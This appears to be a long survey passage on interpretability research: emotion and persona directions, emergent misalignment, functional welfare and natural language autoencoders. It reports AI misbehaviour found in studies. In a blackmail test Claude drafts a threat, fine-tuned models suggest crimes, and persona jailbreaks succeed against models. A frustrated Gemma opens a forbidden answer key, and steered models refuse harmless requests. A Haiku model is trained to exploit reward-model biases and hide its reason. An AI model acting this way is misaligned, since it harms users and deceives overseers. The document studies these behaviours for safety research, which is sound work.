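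This suggests a family of concepts that combine another person's emotion with a fitting response to it. English has a few words for such concepts, such as "pity", which implies both someone's misfortune and a feeling about it. For another person's anger, the nearest word may be "placating". A dialogue in which the speaker notices the anger and shouts back would be a useful test. If the direction remained active there, "placating" would be the wrong word, though "facing someone who is angry" might still fit.

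The combination could also be an artefact of how Claude wrote the dialogues. The researchers assigned the emotions at random, but Claude may have written more convincing dialogues when the two emotions naturally went together, as with an angry customer and an apologetic assistant. The directions would then partly reflect which pairs Claude wrote well. Human-written dialogues that were equally convincing for every pair would help separate these explanations.

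### Emotion deflection

The directions for deflected emotions came from dialogues like Cameron's. The researchers paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion, and generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairs.

Steering shows how deflecting an emotion differs from not having it. In one scene, David's grandmother has died and a friend offers to help. Without steering, David said he felt lost. When the researchers added the direction for deflected sadness, he insisted that he was fine and just needed to be alone. When they subtracted the ordinary "sad" direction, he sounded cheerful and said he was "really excited".

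Each deflection direction has little similarity to the ordinary direction for the same emotion. Anger deflection is closer to "docile" and "hurt", which people may show in place of anger, so it might just be a mixture of such emotions. To test this, the researchers removed from the deflection directions the components that account for 99% of the variation among the ordinary emotion directions. About 80% of each direction's length remained, and the remainder still responded to passages in which people failed to show the emotion. So no weighted combination of the directions for the 171 emotion words comes close to reproducing a deflection direction, although an English phrase can also use words that aren't on the list, such as "not" and "show".

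The anger deflection direction also became active in Claude's own replies when users insulted it, for example by calling it useless, while the ordinary "angry" direction did not. It stayed inactive when users described injustices, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's savings, because Claude did not hold back its negative reaction. In the blackmail test, it became active as Claude drafted a threat in polite, professional language.

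Other cases fit the name "deflection" less well. The direction for deflected anger also responded to some very positive messages. Sofroniew and colleagues cannot explain this, but they suspect a remaining confound. The direction for deflected desperation responded to word puzzles and to code that tries one combination after another. The directions for deflected positive emotions were hard to interpret.

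Whether deflection is more than a lexical gap depends on why these misfits occur. If they are noise, "showing no anger when anger would be normal" probably describes the concept well enough. If the model treats a compliment and a swallowed insult alike for some consistent reason, that phrase is wrong, and the right description might be long or unfamiliar. Researchers could test this by writing new compliments and puzzles and checking which ones activate the directions. They could also remove the directions to see whether that changes how Claude handles both kinds of case.

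English has better words for some of these emotions than for others. When the researchers added the direction for deflected fear to a scene in which a man has received a death threat, he declared, "I'm a man. I'm not afraid of anything." English speakers would call that bravado. The same direction became active when Claude, talking to a user who played a psychotherapist, gathered the courage to voice uncensored thoughts. "Bravado" and "courage" each cover part of what the direction seems to track, but anger deflection has no equally good word. The model may therefore apply one pattern across several emotions, even though English has words for only some of them.

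### Replications in open models

Hollowell's replication used 205,200 new stories, also written by Claude, and a version of Gemma 2 27B not trained as an assistant. The first component explained almost the same share of variation as in Claude (26.7%). Its correlation with pleasantness ratings was 0.72, which is compatible with Claude's 0.81 given that only 45 words have ratings. So a model can acquire this arrangement of emotions just by learning to predict text.

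The correlation with arousal was also close to Claude's, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it formed a clear second component only in the later layers and only with all 171 words. Sun and colleagues had used 27 emotions and found no single component for arousal in three other models. When Hollowell drew random sets of 27 words from his own list, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three. The dimensions a researcher finds can therefore depend on how many words the researcher starts with.

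In his search through 47,274 ordinary documents, about half of the emotion directions were activated most by a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". Random directions did this even more often (66%), so the emotion directions do respond to meaningful words more than chance would predict. For 36 emotions, including "embarrassed", "outraged" and "grateful", the top token was a numeral inside a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which stands for a person's name in anonymised chats. All 36 concern how one person sees or relates to another, but labelling them a category of social emotions could be a mistake, as the grouping may exist only because someone removed the names from the chats.

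Top passages can also hide differences between directions. The "frightened" and "scared" directions shared 19 of their 20 top passages, and 16 fear-related directions mostly responded to the same descriptions of racing hearts. Someone labelling these directions from their top passages would struggle to tell them apart, even if the model uses them differently elsewhere.

A second study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), compared Gemma 2 models of three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), each before and after training to follow instructions, making six models in total. For each pair of models, Hollowell used four-fifths of the emotions to find the rotation and scaling that best matched one model's directions to the other's. He then used the same rotation to predict the directions of the remaining emotions. Across all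 15 pairs, every prediction but one was closer to the correct emotion than to any of the other 170.

The six models arrange the named emotions in nearly the same way, but they may not have arrived at this arrangement independently, because their training data is related and they were given the same stories. Comparing word occurrences alone between two separate sets of stories also matched about 88% of the emotions correctly. Both of Hollowell's studies use directions from stories about named emotions, so they provide no evidence about the speaker-relative directions or deflection.

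One difference between the models may matter for the search for unnamed concepts. In the models without instruction training, the first component's share of the variation fell from 31.6% in the smallest to 26.7% in the largest. Hollowell also computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many components effectively share the variation. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each component, the ratio is

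(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two equal components give a ratio of (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. The ratio rose from 6.9 in the smallest model to 8.4 in the largest, but a simple classifier could tell the 171 emotions apart about equally well at every size. The largest model therefore spreads emotions over more dimensions without sorting them any better into the English categories. Hollowell leaves open what the additional dimensions carry. They might carry distinctions that English doesn't name, or the largest model might store the same distinctions as the smallest one, less compactly.

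### When an emotion's own word becomes readable

Hollowell also tested at which layer each emotion direction points towards its own English word. He used the logit lens, which applies the table that normally scores possible next tokens after the last layer to a direction from an earlier layer. The scores show which tokens the direction would make more likely. Gemma 2 has 256,000 tokens, and 140 of the 171 emotion words are single tokens. Hollowell called the words readable at a layer if their median rank was better than 10,000, roughly the top 4%.

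In the four smaller models, the words were readable from the first layer, with median ranks between 3,700 and 5,100. In the two largest, the median rank started near 128,000, about what chance would give, and was still around 25,000 at layer 21 of 46. At layer 23 it dropped to about 6,300 in one model and 3,700 in the other. The emotions already had a recognisable arrangement well before layer 23, since even the starting numbers for each token separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

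The logit lens can detect a word in an earlier layer only if that layer stores it in the same format as the last one. The largest models may therefore represent "afraid" in their early layers in a format that the final table can't read, rather than spend half their layers working with emotions in a wordless form. Hollowell proposes testing this with a lens trained separately for each layer. The choice of threshold also matters, because the words did not reach the top 1,000 until layer 29 or the top 100 until layer 34. Size may not explain the difference between models either, since Google trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one and the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch.

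Even if a better lens confirmed the result, it would not reveal a concept that English lacks, because each direction comes from stories about an emotion with an English name. At most, it would suggest that the early layers represent an emotion without its word, much as a toddler can recognise anger before learning what it is called.

The words a direction favours can also mislabel it. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to the deflection directions for negative emotions and found that these directions favoured words for the hidden emotion. The anger deflection direction, for example, favoured words for anger, so a label based on those words would have been "anger" and would have left out the deflection.

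## Character traits and states specific to AI models

The emotion directions in Claude mostly follow whichever character is speaking. Developers also want to describe how a model itself tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users or makes things up. People describe each other's tendencies with trait words, and a personality test is an obvious way to find out whether these words suit language models.

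### Personality tests for language models

Sühr, Samadi and Dorner (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave models questionnaires written for humans. They prompted the models to play different personality types to see whether the answers would vary along the Big Five. The five factors separate clearly in human samples, but they did not in the models' answers. A score for extraversion means little if the answers to the extraversion questions are inconsistent with each other. For example, a model that tends to agree with any statement might agree both that it is talkative and that it is quiet.

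Other researchers do find stable traits. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025), models differed significantly on every Big Five trait except neuroticism. This conflicts with Sühr and colleagues less than it seems to, because a model that agrees with everything will reliably score differently from one that agrees with nothing, and that difference need not reflect extraversion. Serapio-García and colleagues offer stronger counterevidence. According to *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), they found better evidence that personality scores were reliable and valid in Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, than in smaller models.

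A model can also represent how human traits fit together without having those traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) recovered factors like the Big Five from the probabilities that models give to trait adjectives. Similarly, an actor can know that talkative people tend to be lively even if he is neither.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that models' answers depend so much on context and wording that models need their own personality theory. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports five factors in 25 models' answers to 240 questions designed for language models, including "responsiveness", "guardedness" and "verbosity". Each half of the data produced nearly the same factors. No factor correlated significantly with a Big Five trait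 after correction for multiple comparisons, but the largest correlation was 0.53, and 25 models are too few to rule out a real overlap.

The Responsiveness factor drew on 11 of the 12 dimensions that the researchers started with. No ordinary trait word covers so much, but the researchers' phrase "good assistant" does. More importantly, direct questions and questions about imagined scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders, even when both targeted the same dimension (average correlation −0.07). Eisenberg and colleagues found a similar gap between people's questionnaire answers and their performance on tasks. The factors may therefore describe how models answer questions about themselves more than how they behave.

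### Persona vectors

Researchers can measure a model's activations while it behaves in a certain way, so they don't have to rely on how it describes itself. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to turn a trait word into a direction in a model's activation space, called a persona vector. To find the vector for sycophancy, they start with the word and a short description. Another language model then writes instructions to flatter, instructions to be candid, and questions that give the model being studied a chance to flatter. The vector is the mean activation for answers that show sycophancy minus the mean for answers that don't.

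The procedure for extracting a persona vector needs only a description of the trait as input, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Subtracting the vector from a model's activations suppresses the trait. Chen and colleagues also found that when fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) moved a model along a persona vector, the model's behaviour usually changed to match. Projecting the training examples onto the vector let them flag, before training, data likely to cause such a change.

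If a model told to be evil writes melodramatically, its "evil" vector will partly represent melodramatic style. The fine-tuning results are evidence against the vector representing only style, because nobody told the fine-tuned models to play a role. Testing the vector on quietly harmful answers and melodramatic harmless ones would distinguish evil from melodrama more directly.

Chen and colleagues also made a vector for hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. "Lying" and "bluffing" both imply that the speaker knowingly misleads people. But neurologists already use a closer word, "confabulation", for what patients do when they fill gaps in their memory without meaning to deceive, so there is no clear lexical gap.

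### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from characters instead of traits. They listed 275 roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", and wrote five sets of instructions for each. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions under each set, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work. Each model therefore gave 1,200 answers per role. Lu and colleagues used another model to filter out answers that didn't play the role. They then averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis to the averages.

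The first component had bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles lined up along it in almost the same way in every pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues then measured where the models' ordinary answers, given without any role and not used to find the component, fell along it. These answers were 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine components, they were between 27% and 50% of the way in.

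To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role-play activations from the average ordinary ones and called the result the Assistant Axis. They needed a new name because each trait word covers only part of it. "Transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" describe the Assistant end, while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" describe the other.

The Big Five personality traits don't describe the axis either. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which had no training as assistants, towards the Assistant end, both described themselves more often as friendly and helpful. But Gemma also described itself less often as outgoing or anxious, while Llama described itself less often as creative or curious. So steering lowered extraversion and neuroticism in Gemma, and openness in Llama. The word "good" also fails to describe the axis, because an angel and a demon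 are about equally far from the Assistant.

Steering changes who the model claims to be. When Qwen is told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answers that it is Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering it further produced the claim that it prayed to "the god of the code". Steering models towards the Assistant end made them more resistant to persona jailbreaks. These prompts get harmful answers by assigning the model a suitable character, and they worked 65–89% of the time without steering.

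The phrase "speaking as the trained assistant and not as another character" conveys most of this, so the axis seems to be a concept that has no single word but can be described in a phrase. A reader of that phrase wouldn't expect the mystical tone that appears when a model is pushed far along the axis, although pushes that large may simply take a model outside its normal range.

"Assistant" may also be the wrong word for what a base model represents. The components in Gemma's base version were nearly identical to those in its assistant version, but Lu and colleagues computed both from text that the assistant version had written, so the base model could have been reacting to differences already in that text. The steering is better evidence of what base models represent, because it made them describe their job as that of a therapist or consultant. "Helpful professional" would fit those answers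 without implying that the model has an assistant character.

The second component is a better place to look for an unfamiliar distinction. In Qwen and Llama, "swarm", "hive" and "egregore" (a group mind in occult writing) are at one end, and "teenager", "amateur" and "procrastinator" are at the other. Lu and colleagues call this collective versus individual, "speaking loosely". But a procrastinator isn't obviously more individual than a hermit, and Qwen's collective end includes "purist". "Fallible human" might describe the other end better, since Llama's list also has "fool" and "comedian". Steering along the component could show which description makes better predictions. The result also depends on the list of roles, and a list with fewer supernatural beings might not produce this component.

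### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

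People would describe the training as "bad car advice" and the result as something like "being evil". Wang and colleagues took this mismatch as a sign that ordinary descriptions fail to capture what the training changes inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these features and narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour.

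They called the strongest feature "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Among the models trained on good or bad advice and code, the change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar themes in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

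The name "toxic persona" fits the feature's most vivid examples. On web text, it responded most strongly to German airmen joking about shooting at mansions, a mock-patriotic history of Texas and a report on awards for sexist remarks. In chats, it responded to requests for an adviser without morals. Wang and colleagues chose "persona" because the feature is particularly sensitive to characters. In comparisons between a persona jailbreak and another kind of jailbreak, it was more active on the persona jailbreak about 93% of the time.

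But the training data that activated the feature was often much milder, and some of the bad advice was technical, calm and only subtly wrong. When Wang and colleagues added the feature to the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. "Toxic" doesn't fit a polite but mistaken answer about brakes. "Inaccurate" doesn't fit the feature either, because steering with it increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors.

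A phrase like "someone who doesn't care who gets hurt" fits the airmen, the immoral adviser and at least some of the bad advice. To test this phrase against "toxic", researchers could write dialogues with a foul-mouthed doctor who gives sound advice and a polite swindler who gives harmful advice. If "toxic" is right, the feature should respond more to the doctor. English also has "villain", which suits the stories about domination and villainous characters that Vetter and colleagues found when they traced their features back to web text. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the reasoning of some of OpenAI's misaligned models. The feature's label may need correcting, but there is little sign that English lacks a word for it.

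Most of the other nine features involve sarcasm or something close to it, including satirical bad advice, scathing reviews and lists of what not to do. In English, sarcasm is a tone and malice is a motive, but in GPT-4o, features that respond to sarcastic text can also cause malicious answers. The common element may be that the speaker recommends the opposite of what is good for the listener. That would be a cross-cutting distinction, though English can express it in a phrase and it is spread over several features. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

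### The functional welfare axis

All these directions come from text that already has a moral or emotional tone. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to study the effect of reward without that tone. They trained several models on a maze made of emoji, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely. A ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment and receipts marked the neutral path. The results were similar when they swapped the emoji.

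For each kind of square, they took the average activation on moves that led to it and subtracted the average for the other two kinds. The reward and punishment directions came out nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.85. The subtraction alone accounts for part of this. Suppose the averages for reward, punishment and path are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have nothing in common. Then

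reward direction = (1, −½, −½)

punishment direction = (−½, 1, −½)

cosine similarity = (−½ − ½ + ¼) / 1.5 = −0.5

The natural baseline is therefore −0.5, not 0. In a summary also titled *How's it going?*, Han describes a better check that subtracts only the path average. This gives +0.5 in the toy example, but the two directions were still opposite in the trained models.

Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, repeated the experiment and found a similarity of −0.86 in Qwen3 14B and −0.54 in Qwen3 4B. The smaller model's figure is barely beyond the baseline, so it adds little evidence. The similarity was +0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B, which never mastered the maze.

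The behavioural evidence is stronger. Han and colleagues found that the punishment direction promotes words for failure and impossibility, and resembles the directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models report feeling bad, doubt themselves, refuse requests and keep abandoning lines of reasoning. Steering also worked on models that had never been trained on the maze, so the maze training seems to have drawn on something the models already had. Among answers to maths questions given with similar confidence, the axis also correlated with whether the answer was correct. The effects largely persisted when the models learned the maze by imitating examples, so they don't depend on reinforcement learning.

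Han and colleagues use "functional welfare" to mean how well things are going for a system relative to its goals, and they make no claim about experience. "Success" would be simpler, but it doesn't explain why steering makes a model refuse harmless requests. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the axis combines noticing failure with overreacting to it. English usually has separate words for these, since a chess player can know she is losing and stay cheerful. "Demoralised" combines them but covers only the bad end of the axis. The title of Han and colleagues' paper, an everyday English question, probably conveys the whole axis better than "welfare" does.

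Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, argue that this definition of welfare is too easy to meet. A model that registers failure might cheat, give up or become cautious, so the label predicts little about its behaviour. They would apply the label only if several signs of distress move together and predict behaviour in new settings. To test this on Gemma 3 27B, they repeatedly told the model that its answers were wrong. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, its replies averaged 4.6 out of 10 for frustration, compared with 0.3 in matched conversations.

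All the signs moved towards distress, but they peaked in different situations. The desperation probe was highest when a user was in crisis, while self-reported bad feelings were highest when the other speaker was dismissive. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that Gemma has "a family of related states" rather than a single one. Seven rejections also raised misbehaviour from 49% to 65%, almost entirely because the model opened a forbidden answer key more often. The frustration and desperation probes predicted misbehaviour, but steering with desperation changed it no more than steering with a random direction did. The steering was slight, so this is only weak evidence that desperation doesn't cause misbehaviour.

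This evidence doesn't justify a single label for Gemma, though one might be justified for larger models. *AI Wellbeing* found that separate measures of functional wellbeing agreed more in larger models. Xiao and colleagues doubt that such measures mean anything, because developers can train a model to produce almost any score, and a bad measure wouldn't cause any outside failure that revealed the problem. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare only has to help explain behaviour, and researchers can check whether it does.

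It is also unclear whose welfare such a direction represents. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then steered the models with a pleasant or unpleasant direction while they reread the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before asking which zone to continue in. In five of seven models, pleasant steering reliably made the model favour that zone, even though the text was identical. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit. The models seem to have stored the pleasantness as a fact about the place rather than a record of how they had felt.

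Berg and Kaiser built their direction from passages about emotions, so the maze axis may work differently. Researchers could test this by having a model read about another player who keeps landing on punished squares. If the axis responds as strongly as it does to the model's own failures, it represents things going badly for someone, whether the model or another player, and "the model's welfare" is too narrow a label.

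## Measuring how much of an activation English can express

Labels like "toxic persona" and "functional welfare" each describe a single direction. Researchers can also translate a whole activation into English and measure how much is lost. The loss has several possible causes besides the limits of what English can express.

### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the main method. A natural language autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a passage of English, instead of from a few dictionary directions as a sparse autoencoder does. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to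 a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces a new list of numbers as its reconstruction of the activation. Neither receives the text that the original model was reading.

Both models train on the same reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length one, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to bring AR(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, because it outputs words, which can't be changed by small amounts. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

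A plain copy of a language model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers give the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations at the ends of the snippets, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

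The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that h̄ is (0.5, 0.5). Each is at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from the average. If the reconstructions are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each has an error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Returning the average every time would score 0.

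The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of Claude's activation at the end of that line, before it had written anything, mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Steering Claude with the difference between the two activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the description had picked up something that Claude used. But the description also quoted "Wearing my white jacket",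 which appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Reasons for the shortfall

The FVE roughly doubled during training although English did not change, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 30% of what is in an activation is beyond words. The score also depends on how much data the researchers use. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, reached 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 documents, while Anthropic had reached 0.75 with 100,000.

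Short descriptions are another possible cause. The FVE dropped substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed descriptions to two or three sentences, so descriptions longer than the usual few hundred tokens might raise it. The verbaliser's word choice is also partly random, which adds some error. Part of the variation may be noise, or details that aren't concepts, such as the exact position of a comma.

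*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) suggests three reasons why a description might lack useful information. The information may not be in the activation, training may not reward the verbaliser for reporting it, or the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet. The paper reports signs of the last two in Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. But for models with a secret word, descriptions kept getting better at revealing the word for most of the training.

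They also found that a model can fail to report something that English expresses easily. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better reading English descriptions of a few of its own activations than reading the text itself. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not use well when it answered directly.

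*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found information in activations that the descriptions missed. Models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then answered them again without the hint to show whether it had caused their original answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. English can easily express "the hint changed the answer", so a gap in the language can't explain this part of the shortfall.

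### Concepts too small to affect the score

FVE adds up errors over the whole activation, so a concept matters only in proportion to the variance it accounts for. Suppose the direction for anger deflection accounts for 0.5% of the variance. One verbaliser conveys it perfectly and has an FVE of 0.700. Another conveys everything else equally well but never mentions deflection. Its error is larger by 0.5% of the total variance, so its FVE is

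0.700 − 0.005 = 0.695

The second verbaliser has lost the whole concept, but a reader who saw only these two scores would probably attribute the difference to chance.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how researchers measure variance. Suppose activations vary in two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 99 in one and 1 in the other. A description that conveys the first perfectly and the second not at all has an FVE of 0.99. If the researchers first rescale both directions to the same variance, which is called whitening, the same description scores 0.5. *Oracle Lens*, a related tool for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, reports scores of 0.17 to 0.19 in whitened space. The tool and the model differ from Anthropic's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They also don't show that English misses more than 80% of what Qwen3.6-27B represents.

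Some true information can't improve the score at all. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for activations and reconstructions of length one. If μ is the average of all the activations that a description could refer to, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). These average to zero, so the smallest error without a description is 2. A description that narrows the options to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) leaves the error at 2, because those two also average to zero. Similarly, if love and hatred pointed in opposite directions, a verbaliser would get no reward for writing that a character feels strongly about someone unless it also said which of the two the character feels.

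To reward such information, Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a model that removes noise added to the activation. In the example, the noisy activation might lie between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the description would then show which one it came from. With this change, the descriptions remained about as useful, and unsupported claims increased less during training.

### High scores from the wrong words

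FVE can also overstate how much English expresses, because the loss does not depend on words having their usual meanings. Suppose a verbaliser swapped "angry" and "calm" in every description, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would not change, but a human reader would get the emotion wrong each time. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling of the texts leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so even a perfect score cannot guarantee that people understand the descriptions correctly.

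In practice, the text stays readable because of the warm start and a penalty on the verbaliser for drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. In some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

FVE could miss concepts that English has no words for, because a verbaliser might express them by misusing familiar words. For example, it might write "wistful" whenever a character is relieved that someone declined an offer, and the reconstructor could learn this meaning. The FVE would then be high, even though the English text would not convey the concept to anyone else.

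Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend much on private codes overall. But translation could remove a code for one rare concept without noticeably lowering the FVE, for the same reason as in the 0.5% example.

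Private codes do occur in simpler settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor learned to rely on false wording. When Dingeto replaced it with a reconstructor that had never seen that autoencoder's descriptions, reliance on the false wording mostly disappeared, but reliance on true claims remained.

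Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters by starting one autoencoder from false summaries, which they asked Claude to write. After the warm start, it had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an autoencoder started from normal summaries. By the end of training, their scores were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.70. But a separate model judged only 0.7% of the claims from the autoencoder started from false summaries to be plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other.

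The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of this result. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder using only the last paragraph of each summary, the part about the final token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. So an FVE near 0.7 may be weak evidence that a description has captured a character's state of mind.

### False claims in the descriptions

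The normal descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, which show that 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Lek and colleagues checked the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text.

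The judge saw only the text up to the activation, so it would reject even a correct claim about something the model had inferred or planned. But many of the rejected claims are plainly wrong. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description had "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of the invented surnames look a lot like the real one, which suggests how a false claim can help reconstruct the activation.

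Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to find out which ones the reconstructor relies on. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the change in error isn't a reliable way to check whether a single claim is true. Repetition is a somewhat useful check, since claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

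The second pattern matters for concepts that have no word. For Cameron, who shows no anger at losing a promotion, a verbaliser might write "secretly furious" or "at peace with the decision". Either description could be false, but both are close enough to the situation to help the reconstructor, so training could reward them even if a better phrase exists.

Dingeto changed claims instead of deleting them, for example by replacing a fact with a false alternative. The reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims about ordinary web text. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the general topic. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the topic, which suggests that many of the specifics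 were never in the activation.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the claims worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude models. In Zhang and Turner's normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose in three open models. Differences in the models or the judges could explain the disagreement. None of these studies found that claims became more accurate as FVE rose under normal training.

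Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions let a reader tell a true account of a conversation from slightly altered ones. A score of 0% means the reader did no better than with the wrong evidence, and 100% means it ranked the accounts perfectly. A language model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation, but when it read only the description, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The descriptions worked much better for identifying which of several conversations an account referred to. Psychological labels require the harder task of telling similar accounts apart, because "composure" and "anger deflection" differ only in small details.

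Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, descriptions often state that Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such statements became less common when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. "Belief" is a folk-psychological word, and a verbaliser that learned to write from human text will probably use such words even for states they don't quite fit.

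### A general concept that the dictionary missed

Natural language autoencoders can still find concepts that sparse autoencoders miss. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades a model's answers during training. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Claude learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so.

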